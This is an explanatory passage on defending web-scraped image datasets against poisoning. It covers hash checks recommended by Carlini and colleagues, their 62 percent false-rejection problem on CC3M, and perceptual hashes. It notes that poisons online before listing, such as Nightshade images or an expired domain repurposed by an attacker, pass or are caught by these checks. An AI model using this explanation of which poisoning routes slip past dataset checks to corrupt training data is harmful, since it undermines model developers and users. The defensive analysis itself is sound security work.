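For datasets that distribute only web addresses, Carlini and colleagues recommend using cryptographic hashes, which take very little computing, to detect images that have changed since the publisher listed them. The publisher uses a function such as SHA-256 to turn each original file into a short code and includes that code in the dataset. After downloading the files, the developer repeats the calculation and discards any file whose code differs.

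The check detects when an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures with poisons. It cannot detect a poison that was already online when the publisher listed it, because the publisher computed the hash from the poisoned file. Altered pictures that an ordinary Nightshade user posts on a personal website would therefore always pass.

A hash check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as when a website resizes them. Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million of CC3M's 3.3 million original images still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 62 percent of the images a developer could still download.

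COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which tolerate such changes. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can design an image to get past them. A clean-caption poisoner may not need to make this effort, because a poisoned copy of Biscuit's photograph should have almost the same perceptual hash as the original.

The developer also has to run the check. Two older face datasets included cryptographic hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could verify them. After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added optional hash verification to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they had observed.
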